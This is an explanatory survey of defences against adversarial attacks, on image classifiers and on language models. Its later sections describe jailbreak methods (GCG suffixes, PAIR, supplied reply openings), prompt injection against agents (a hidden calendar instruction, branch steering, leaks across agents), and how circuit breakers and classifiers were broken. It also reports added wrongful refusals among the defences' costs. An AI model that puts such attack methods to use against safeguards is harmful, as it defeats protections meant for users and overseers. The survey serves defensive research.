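By 2020, nearly every paper that proposed a defence tested it with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose thirteen such defences from leading conferences and greatly reduced the accuracy of all of them using existing techniques. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

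One of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, masked gradients on purpose. Each layer of the network kept its k largest values and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image could alter which values were kept, so the scores changed abruptly and the gradient was valid only over a minute distance. Its creators claimed 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step, which smoothed out the abrupt changes. After 100 steps, their attack had reduced accuracy to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone gives far higher robust accuracy, so adding k-Winners-Take-All had made the network less robust.

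Another defence was designed to detect adversarial images rather than classify them correctly. It added random noise to each image and rejected those whose scores changed too much, because adversarial images were thought to be more sensitive to noise. The published detection rate was 71.4%. To evade the detector, Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image from another class and altered the attacked image until the network gave both nearly the same scores. The simpler version of the detector then caught only 17% of the attacks. When they also averaged over the noise, it caught none, and the classifier was wrong every time.

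Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and evaded all of them, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, a 2026 paper that reviews the history of defences.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the tests of the thirteen defences had been too weak to support the claims made for them, but not that the ideas behind the defences were worthless. They also concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

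### A standard test

A test that depends on an expert's ingenuity is hard to repeat across hundreds of models. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built a fixed one called AutoAttack. It combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD that uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss and sets its own step size
- the same method with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn
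- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the label
- Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs and makes up to 5,000 queries

The self-adjusting PGD begins with steps of twice the budget so that it can explore the whole allowed region. At set checkpoints, if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point found so far.

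The new loss deals with a common cause of masked gradients. A network that multiplies all its scores by 100 still picks the same labels, but its probabilities become so extreme that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero. Croce and Hein instead used

loss = −(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

where z_y is the score of the correct label. If the scores are 10, 6 and 2 and the first label is correct, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. With scores of 1,000, 600 and 200, it is still −0.5. The loss becomes positive once a wrong label has the highest score.

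Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. A low score is conclusive because anyone can check the adversarial images AutoAttack found. An attack designed for a particular defence might still succeed where AutoAttack fails, so a high score is weaker evidence. Croce and Hein therefore recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

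Croce, Hein and other researchers then launched RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack with fixed limits on the size of the perturbation. Researchers can now compare defences under the same attack, whereas in earlier papers they had each chosen their own.

### A guarantee from random noise

A certified defence proves that a network is safe from attack on a given image, which failed attacks cannot prove, however many are tried. In 2019, most certification methods could not handle networks large enough for ImageNet. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) showed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* how to build a certified defence from any classifier that classifies noisy images well.

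Randomized smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds independent random noise to every pixel value of each copy, and asks an ordinary classifier to label them. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the top label has probability p_A under this noise and the runner-up has probability p_B, no change to the image with an ℓ2 size below R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where

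R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

Suppose σ is 0.5 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, and the classifier labels 90% of noisy copies "stop sign" and 10% "speed limit". Then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

An attacker could change one pixel value by up to 163 brightness steps, or 100 values by 16 steps each, and the classifier would still output "stop sign".

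The proof considers the worst classifier that could have produced these percentages. When the attacker shifts the image, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. With only two labels, the most vulnerable classifier has a straight boundary at right angles to the shift. After a shift of size d, the probability of "stop sign" is still at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ )

For d = 0.5, this is Φ(1.28 − 1), or about 61%, so "stop sign" still has a majority. The figure falls to 50% at d = 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

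In practice, the probabilities have to be estimated. For each image, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and another 100,000 to compute a cautious lower limit on its probability. The certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying an ImageNet image took 110 seconds, while getting a label without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

The smoothed classifier's certified accuracy at a given radius is the percentage of test images that it labels correctly with a guarantee of at least that radius. The table shows results for ImageNet.

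| ℓ2 radius | Noise level σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes pictures harder to recognise. The guarantees are also small compared with the ℓ∞ budgets used elsewhere. Changing every value in a 224-by-224 colour picture by one brightness step has an ℓ2 size of about 1.5. The standard ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet, 4/255, allows every value to change by four steps, which has an ℓ2 size of about 6.1. Even the largest radius in the table would not cover this budget.

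### The cost in ordinary accuracy

A developer deciding whether to use adversarial training needs to know how much it reduces clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models on RobustBench with standard models. The table gives the most robust model for each test. The last column gives the average gap in clean accuracy between robust and standard models, using only pairs with exactly the same network design.

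| Test and budget | Robust models | Best model, clean accuracy | Best model, robust accuracy | Average gap, same design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% | −7.92 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% | −4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% | −13.96 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% | −8.52 points |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, compared with ten in CIFAR-10. All 30 ImageNet models had an exact match, but the CIFAR averages cover only the 41, 9 and 10 models that had one. Bunzel also gives averages that use similar designs where no exact match exists. With these included, the average gap for CIFAR-100 is 17.47 points. This is probably too large, because the comparison for the best model implies a standard accuracy of 95.34%, the same figure that the paper uses for a similar network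 on the much easier CIFAR-10.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured in 2017 to about three-quarters for the best model, even though AutoAttack is a harder test than theirs. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. The leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024, so these figures may not reflect the latest defences.

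Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off is unavoidable. Bunzel cites one theoretical analysis that finds it inherent and other work that claims to reconcile the two goals. The comparison can't settle this, because it shows only what existing training methods have achieved.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* says that adversarial training scales poorly to larger models and that robustness to one threat model does not carry over to another. It concludes that no current defence offers a satisfactory combination of scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness to the attacks that matter for deployed systems handling both images and text.

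### Images outside the budget

A network with high robust accuracy resists small changes to photographs, but its categories might still differ from people's. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. The most robust, a Swin-L network, had 79.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255. These figures come from a sample of 1,000 images, so they have a margin of error of about three points and are consistent with the best ImageNet result on RobustBench.

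The researchers used an image generator to make pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. For labels A and B, such as "lion" and "golden retriever", they searched for a picture that minimised

−log P₁(A | picture) − log P₂(B | picture)

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities the two classifiers give. The sum is small only when the first classifier is confident of A and the second is confident of B. The search used no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it. It produced 1,008 images, three for each combination of six pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs of labels.

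Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 168 images each, which gave ten judgments per image. The table shows how often a prediction matched an individual person's choice.

| Source of the prediction | Images | Match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each of the four classifiers | Built to make it disagree with another | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority of the other participants | The same images | 85.0–86.8% |
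| Each of the four classifiers | Built using only the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| Each of 17 other robust classifiers | All 1,008 | 60.7–73.2% |

In the first row, two classifiers give opposite answers to every image, so a person's choice always matches exactly one of them, and the average across the four has to be about 50%. An individual classifier could still have done much better than the others. In a simulation, a classifier with the same category preferences as people matched about 86% of choices. None of the four came close to that, even on images that participants were certain about.

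The other 17 classifiers provide broader evidence because the researchers did not use them to make the images. On average, they matched a person's choice 67.3% of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often, though 17 models are too few to rule out a modest link.

These results are consistent with the classifiers' robust accuracy, because the generated pictures were not small alterations of photographs. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains a classifier's answers only within the perturbation budget around natural images. The min-max formula does not directly determine where the boundary between "lion" and "golden retriever" should lie for pictures farther from those images, such as pictures from an image generator or a camera in thick fog.

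## Defending language models

Developers can train a language model on attack prompts paired with refusals, much as they can train an image classifier on adversarial images paired with the correct labels. They can also place separate filters around the model, or design the application so that a successful attack can do little damage.

### Training on attack examples

Text has no agreed perturbation budget, so no set of training attacks covers everything an attacker might type. R2D2 is a version of the open model Mistral-7B trained to resist suffixes found by greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared it with Mistral's ordinary chat model. GCG succeeded on 88.7% of harmful requests to the ordinary model and 7.8% of those to R2D2. But PAIR, in which one language model rewrites prompts to attack another,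 still succeeded on 59.9% of requests to R2D2, compared with 69.5% of those to the ordinary model.

R2D2 also scored 6.00 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, while the ordinary model scored 7.60. The two models differ in other parts of their training, so adversarial training may not explain the whole gap.

### Circuit breakers

Refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, so it does little once an attacker gets the model past them. Zou and colleagues tried to disrupt the internal processing that produces harmful text, whatever the prompt. They call this a circuit breaker.

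They used two sets of training text. One contained harmful replies, and the other contained ordinary conversations and correct refusals. In the harmful set, they removed the requests and kept only the replies, because a model that refuses the request never enters the internal state they wanted to change. They then adjusted the model to minimise

c₁ · max(0, cos(h_new(harmful), h_old(harmful))) + c₂ · ‖h_new(ordinary) − h_old(ordinary)‖₂

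Here h_old and h_new are lists of the model's internal values before and after the change. Their cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the model's internal values for harmful text until they are at right angles to the original ones, and the second keeps the values for ordinary text the same. A model with circuit breakers tends to break off into a refusal or incoherent text, and it takes no more computation to run than before.

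The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with.

| Attack | Mistral | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Start of the reply supplied | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

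The researchers had not trained the models on any of these attacks. The method also worked on a vision-language model, cutting its compliance by 84% under a projected gradient descent attack on the image.

MT-Bench scores fell by less than 1%, but that test contains few requests that an overly cautious model would refuse. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, Llama 3's rate of wrongful refusals rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, and Mistral's from 2.0% to 3.4%.

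The training data for circuit breakers need to cover the harms the developer wants to prevent. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, protection was strongest within that category, and training on narrow categories such as cybercrime generalised less well than training on broad ones. Circuit breakers also can't stop an attack that makes a model mislabel a picture, because no label is harmful in itself. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate against models with circuit breakers using a stronger white-box attack, which suggests that the original results were too optimistic, at least for attackers who have the weights.

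### Classifiers on input and output

A developer can defend a model without changing it by using other programs to check its inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version, which aims to stop universal jailbreaks that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The developer first writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes thousands of requests and replies on both kinds of topic. Other programs translate and paraphrase this text and wrap it in known jailbreaks. Anthropic used the results to train two classifiers, both language models. The permitted topics teach the classifiers not to block everything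 that mentions chemistry.

The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it and, after each token, estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the program stops the reply. Users can therefore read the reply as it is generated instead of waiting for a check at the end.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of a protected language model, with prizes of up to $15,000. They had to use a single method to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

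The prototype refused too many harmless requests for ordinary use, so the researchers built a more practical version. In an automated test, the protected model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The new version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. The strongest evidence of security, however, comes from the prototype, not from the version with the low refusal rate.

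### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that Anthropic later found ways past the pair of classifiers in testing, though two of these attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. They replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads each reply together with its prompt, which was more secure but cost 50% more to run.

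They reduced the computation needed by checking most traffic with a probe. A probe multiplies the protected model's internal values by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for harm. The model has to compute those values anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would take about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion. Using the model's internal values also partly achieves what Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt called safety-capability parity.

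The probe has to judge every token, but the training labels apply only to whole conversations. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless question and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues gave the loss at token t a weight of

w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / (sum of exp(z/τ) over all tokens)

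Here z_t is the probe's score, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ controls how strongly the weight favours high scores. With τ = 1 and scores of −3, −3 and 2, the third token gets about 99% of the weight. Low scores on the opening of a harmful conversation therefore add almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation adds a large one.

In the final system, the probe scores all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The decision on that traffic then depends on a weighted average of the two scores. The table compares four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

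| Design | Attackers' queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and reply | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

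The new design clearly saves computing, but most of the reported improvement in refusal rate did not come from it. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% published for the original classifiers, but in their own measurements the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

The evidence that the final system is the most secure is also thin, because it is based on so few vulnerabilities. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would reveal about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If queries were independent, there would still be a 12% chance of finding one or none.

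### Separating instructions from data

Classifiers that look for dangerous knowledge do little against prompt injection, because an injected instruction may involve only sending an ordinary email. Developers can train a model to give instructions in web pages less authority than those from its user, or mark untrusted text so that it stands out. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) points out that these methods rely on learned behaviour and so offer no guarantee.

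*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes a stricter rule: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger any harmful action. According to the paper, this limits what an agent can do, and a general-purpose agent built on current models is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, applies this idea with two language models. A planner sees the user's request but no untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. If a woman asks when a museum opens on Sunday, the system works like this:

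1. The planner writes a short program that opens the museum's page, has the quarantined model find the Sunday hours, and displays the result.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and opens the page.
3. The quarantined model reads the page, including any hidden instruction to add "buy a pineapple" to her calendar.
4. The interpreter stores the quarantined model's answer as a value and displays it.

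The hidden instruction might make the quarantined model give the wrong hours, but it can't add a calendar entry, because the program contains no such step.

This separation does not protect the data that flow through the program. Suppose the user asks the agent to email a summary of some notes to the address given in them. An attacker who can edit the notes can change the address without adding a step. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's defense, which attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may read it. The interpreter checks these records against a policy before allowing or blocking each action. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally proves that isolating the planner stops an injection from adding actions, but that private information can still leak if the values carry no such records. In one of its examples, an attacker who can see what a request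 contained can learn something about private notes even if the request was blocked.

### What the separation stops and what it costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent delegates work to others. When each agent had its own copy of CaMeL, the first agent could put text from a web page into its instructions to a second agent, whose planner then treated that text as a trusted request. The researchers fixed this with multi-CaMeL, which passes instructions and data between agents separately. Their tests used a version of the AgentDojo benchmark with 949 combinations of task and attack, and no policies on data.

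| Model | Attack success rate, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. The SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL's published code, which may have affected CaMeL's score. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the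 success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

Part of the loss occurs because CaMeL's planner has to write its program before seeing any tool output, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output and then decide how to use it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of every tool's output format before CaMeL performed reasonably well. CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median AgentDojo task.

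Planning without seeing what will happen is even harder for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out in advance what to do in each situation that might arise, such as a cookie banner covering the page. The resulting programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

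Foerster and colleagues also describe an attack they call branch steering, in which a misleading image on the screen makes the program take a branch that the planner wrote for another situation. Policies help little against this attack because a click at some point on the screen could do almost anything, whereas an instruction to send an email has a clear meaning that a policy can check.

### Does longer reasoning help?

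OpenAI researchers tested whether letting a reasoning model take more intermediate steps before it answers makes it harder to attack. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) describes how they gave o1-preview and o1-mini more computing time to reason, without training them against the attacks. The models became more robust to a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attacks' success rate fell towards zero. There were important exceptions in which more reasoning did not make the models more reliable. The paper also explores new attacks aimed at reasoning models.

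Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, that longer reasoning also made smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 more robust, but only if the attacker couldn't see the intermediate steps. When the steps were visible, it consistently made them less robust. This may be because each extra step is another chance to reveal forbidden content. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of containing such content, the chance that at least one did would be about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000.

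*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helped most when a model was already fairly robust, for example because its developer had trained it on attacked data. It proposes that reasoning helps a model follow its safety instructions only if the attacked input resembles something the model has learned to handle. On this account, longer reasoning adds to the benefit of adversarial training but can't replace it. Longer reasoning also requires more computation for every answer, including answers to harmless requests.

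### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 known jailbreaks and adjusts a filter until it blocks 990 of them. The measured attack success rate is 1%, but a real attacker can choose one of the ten that still work or keep rewording a blocked prompt until it gets through. The list is also out of date from the start, because its prompts worked on earlier models and the developer may have trained the new model to refuse them.

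*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections with adaptive attacks. The attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had reached a similar conclusion about image defences seven years earlier.

Testing a language model properly is harder than testing an image classifier. Nasr and colleagues note that gradient methods requiring little compute break most image defences better than any person could, so a fixed program such as AutoAttack is a useful minimum test. For language models, skilled people, whose time is expensive, were still finding attacks that automatic searches missed.

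The 0.0% for GPT-5.5 without CaMeL shows how a stored list of attacks can stop being informative. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the result may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model's resistance. CaMeL's own zeros have firmer support because, if the software is correct, its design prevents injected text from adding an action, even in future attacks. This protection does not cover false information or injected text that influences which branch the program takes.

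### How much effort an attack takes

Nasr and colleagues ask whether a defence can be broken at all, and assume an attacker with ample computing power. By their standard, a defence is not secure if an attacker can break it with a day of computation on a cluster of processors. A company may also want to know how difficult an attack is, since a safeguard that takes experts days to break will stop many people who have only an hour.

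Experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needed 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released only six months earlier, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report says that the effort required is rising for certain models and kinds of request, so the figure does not describe the whole industry.

Anthropic also tested its classifiers in prize competitions. Participants found four universal jailbreaks for the separate input and output classifiers, after a self-reported average of 27 hours each. They found one for the single classifier that replaced the pair, after 100 hours. They found none for the two-stage design with a small and a larger classifier, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Participants found none for the final system in about 1,736 hours.

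Those 1,736 hours are a total for all participants, so they are weak evidence of what one persistent attacker could do in a few hundred. Anthropic's central estimate for the original competition was 4,720 hours, or about 12 for each person invited. If most people gave up that early, few reached the 27 hours that a universal jailbreak later took on average.

Expert hours also become a less useful measure as attackers automate the search for attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models. The model outperformed human attackers on scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' indirect prompt injection competition. Its attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones, which suggests that the later models are harder to break even for an automated attacker.

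## How an attack differs from natural distribution shift

A natural distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Unlike an attack, it is not designed to cause errors. For example, a classifier trained on photographs taken in sunshine may be used in fog, where it makes more mistakes, or a camera maker may change its lenses. Attacks and shifts both raise a model's error rate, and some researchers see them as results of the same weakness, but a defence against one often does little against the other.

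### Three average losses

Let f be a model, L its loss, D the distribution of the training data and D′ the distribution of the data the model meets in use. Three averages describe how badly it does:

training distribution: average over (x, y) from D of L(f(x), y)

shifted distribution: average over (x, y) from D′ of L(f(x), y)

under attack: average over (x, y) from D of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

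If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, each average is an error rate. Suppose a classifier gets 2% of sunny photographs wrong and 20% of foggy ones. If 90% of its training photographs are sunny and the rest are foggy, the first average is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. In a town where 90% of photographs are foggy, the second is 18.2%. The shift changes how often each kind of photograph appears, but not the classifier's error rate on either kind. An attacker who can find a change that produces a wrong label for 95% of sunny photographs and 95% of foggy ones raises the third average to 95%, whatever the mix of photographs.

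The third average can never be lower than the first, because the attacker can leave the image unchanged. The second can be lower than the first, for instance in a town with no fog. Neither the second nor the third sets a bound on the other, because fog changes most pixels by far more than a typical attack budget allows.

The first two losses are averages over fixed distributions, whereas the worst change δ depends on the model, so retraining the model alters it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains why it matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker moves first and settles on a method that ignores the defender's model, the resulting inputs have a fixed distribution, and the defender can collect samples and train on them, as with any other shift. If the attacker moves second and uses the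 model to build the inputs, the defender has no fixed distribution to learn.

### Random changes and chosen ones

The linear classifier with 150,528 pixel values shows how much the choice of δ matters. Moving every value by one brightness step in the direction that raised the score shifted it by εmn, or 5.9. If a coin toss decides the direction for each pixel instead, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it. The average shift is then zero, and its typical size, if all the weights are equally large, is

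εm√n = (1/255) × 0.01 × 388 ≈ 0.015

The chosen signs have √n, or about 388, times as much effect as random ones. They raise the classifier's confidence that a picture shows a cat from 5% to 95%, while a typical random change that also raises it brings it only to 5.1%. Random signs would match the attack only if each pixel changed by 388 brightness steps, but an image file has only 255. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, cite earlier proofs that the gap grows with the square root of the number of inputs for linear classifiers and some more general ones.

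Training on random noise does little to prepare a network for an attack, because the noise often leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with their fast gradient sign method. An ordinary maxout network mislabelled 89.4% of the attacked digits. A network trained with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel mislabelled 86.2%, and one trained with random amounts between −ε and ε mislabelled 90.4%. Training on attacked digits cut the error rate to 17.9%.

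Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, made the same comparison on a larger scale, with 229 models and seven datasets. They measured probabilistic robustness, the chance that a network keeps its correct answer when random noise disturbs the image. The table shows results for one network design on CIFAR-10. The noise columns cover only images that the network labels correctly without noise, and each noise level is the largest change to any pixel on a 0-to-1 scale.

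| Training | Clean accuracy | Still correct, noise up to 0.03 | Up to 0.08 | Up to 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 76.19% | 47.07% | 0.0% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 90.92% | 70.48% | 0.0% |
| With PGD attacks | 83.83% | 99.63% | 97.89% | 94.85% | 46.34% |

The ordinary network withstands nearly all random changes of up to 0.03, or about eight brightness steps, but AutoAttack fools it on every image, so a tester who tried only random noise would wrongly think the network safe.

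Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves resistance to random noise "for free", though they list lower clean accuracy among its drawbacks. This drawback matters most when the noise is slight. If noise never corrects a mistake, the ordinary network labels about 0.9485 × 0.9764 = 92.6% of all test images correctly at the lowest noise level, while the adversarially trained network labels only 83.5% correctly. At the highest level, the ordinary network labels 44.6% correctly and the adversarially trained one 79.5%. A developer who expects only slight random noise would do better to train on noise than on adversarial examples.

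### A second ImageNet test set

Experimenters still have to add random noise to a picture. To test classifiers on new photographs, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second test set, now known as ImageNetV2, by repeating the process that had produced the first. They took photographs that had been uploaded to the same website, Flickr, at around the same time as the originals. They then paid online workers to check the labels using the original instructions, and kept 10,000 images.

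Every classifier did worse on the new photographs, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points.

| Classifier | Original test set | New test set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PNASNet (best on the original set) | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations. The new photographs might have been harder by chance, but with 10,000 of them, chance accounts for about one point either way. Researchers might have tuned their models to the old test set after years of reusing it. In that case recent models should have gained little on the new set, yet the results followed a line in the opposite direction:

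new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

Each extra point of accuracy on the old set came with slightly more than a point on the new one. That left a difference between the two distributions as the explanation for the drop in accuracy. When the researchers kept only the easiest candidate images, the classifiers returned almost exactly to their original accuracy.

So the best classifiers lost about as much accuracy as five years of research had gained, because of a difference that the researchers had tried hard to avoid. An attack does far more damage, and it also changes which model is best. The classifiers' ranking hardly changed on the new photographs, so a developer who picked the one with the highest ordinary accuracy would still have picked well. In the CIFAR-10 comparison above, however, the network with the highest clean accuracy is one of two that score zero under attack.

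### Does robustness to artificial changes carry over?

Collecting new photographs is expensive, so researchers often alter existing ones. ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2018, applies 15 kinds of corruption to test photographs, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include noise, blur, simulated weather and heavy compression, and none of them depends on the model under test.

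Protecting a network against one kind of image corruption can make it less accurate on another. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained an ImageNet network on noisy images. Its accuracy on the benchmark's Gaussian noise rose from 40.3% to 67.5%, but its accuracy on fog fell from 60.0% to 54.0%. Unintended differences that people can hardly see also mattered. On the most severe Gaussian noise, the network was 57% accurate when the researchers added the noise themselves, but 10% accurate on the published files, which had also gone through JPEG compression.

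In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to find out whether robustness to artificial changes predicts robustness to natural ones. They counted a test set as natural if all its images were unmodified, which included ImageNetV2 but excluded ImageNet-C.

They first had to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy, because a better classifier usually does better on every test set. They defined effective robustness as

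ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the model's accuracy on the original and shifted test sets, and β gives the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same acc₁. If we use the line from ImageNetV2 as a rough β, an ordinary model with 80% accuracy on the original set should score 68.6% on the new one. A model with the same original accuracy that scores 70% on the new set has an effective robustness of 1.4 points.

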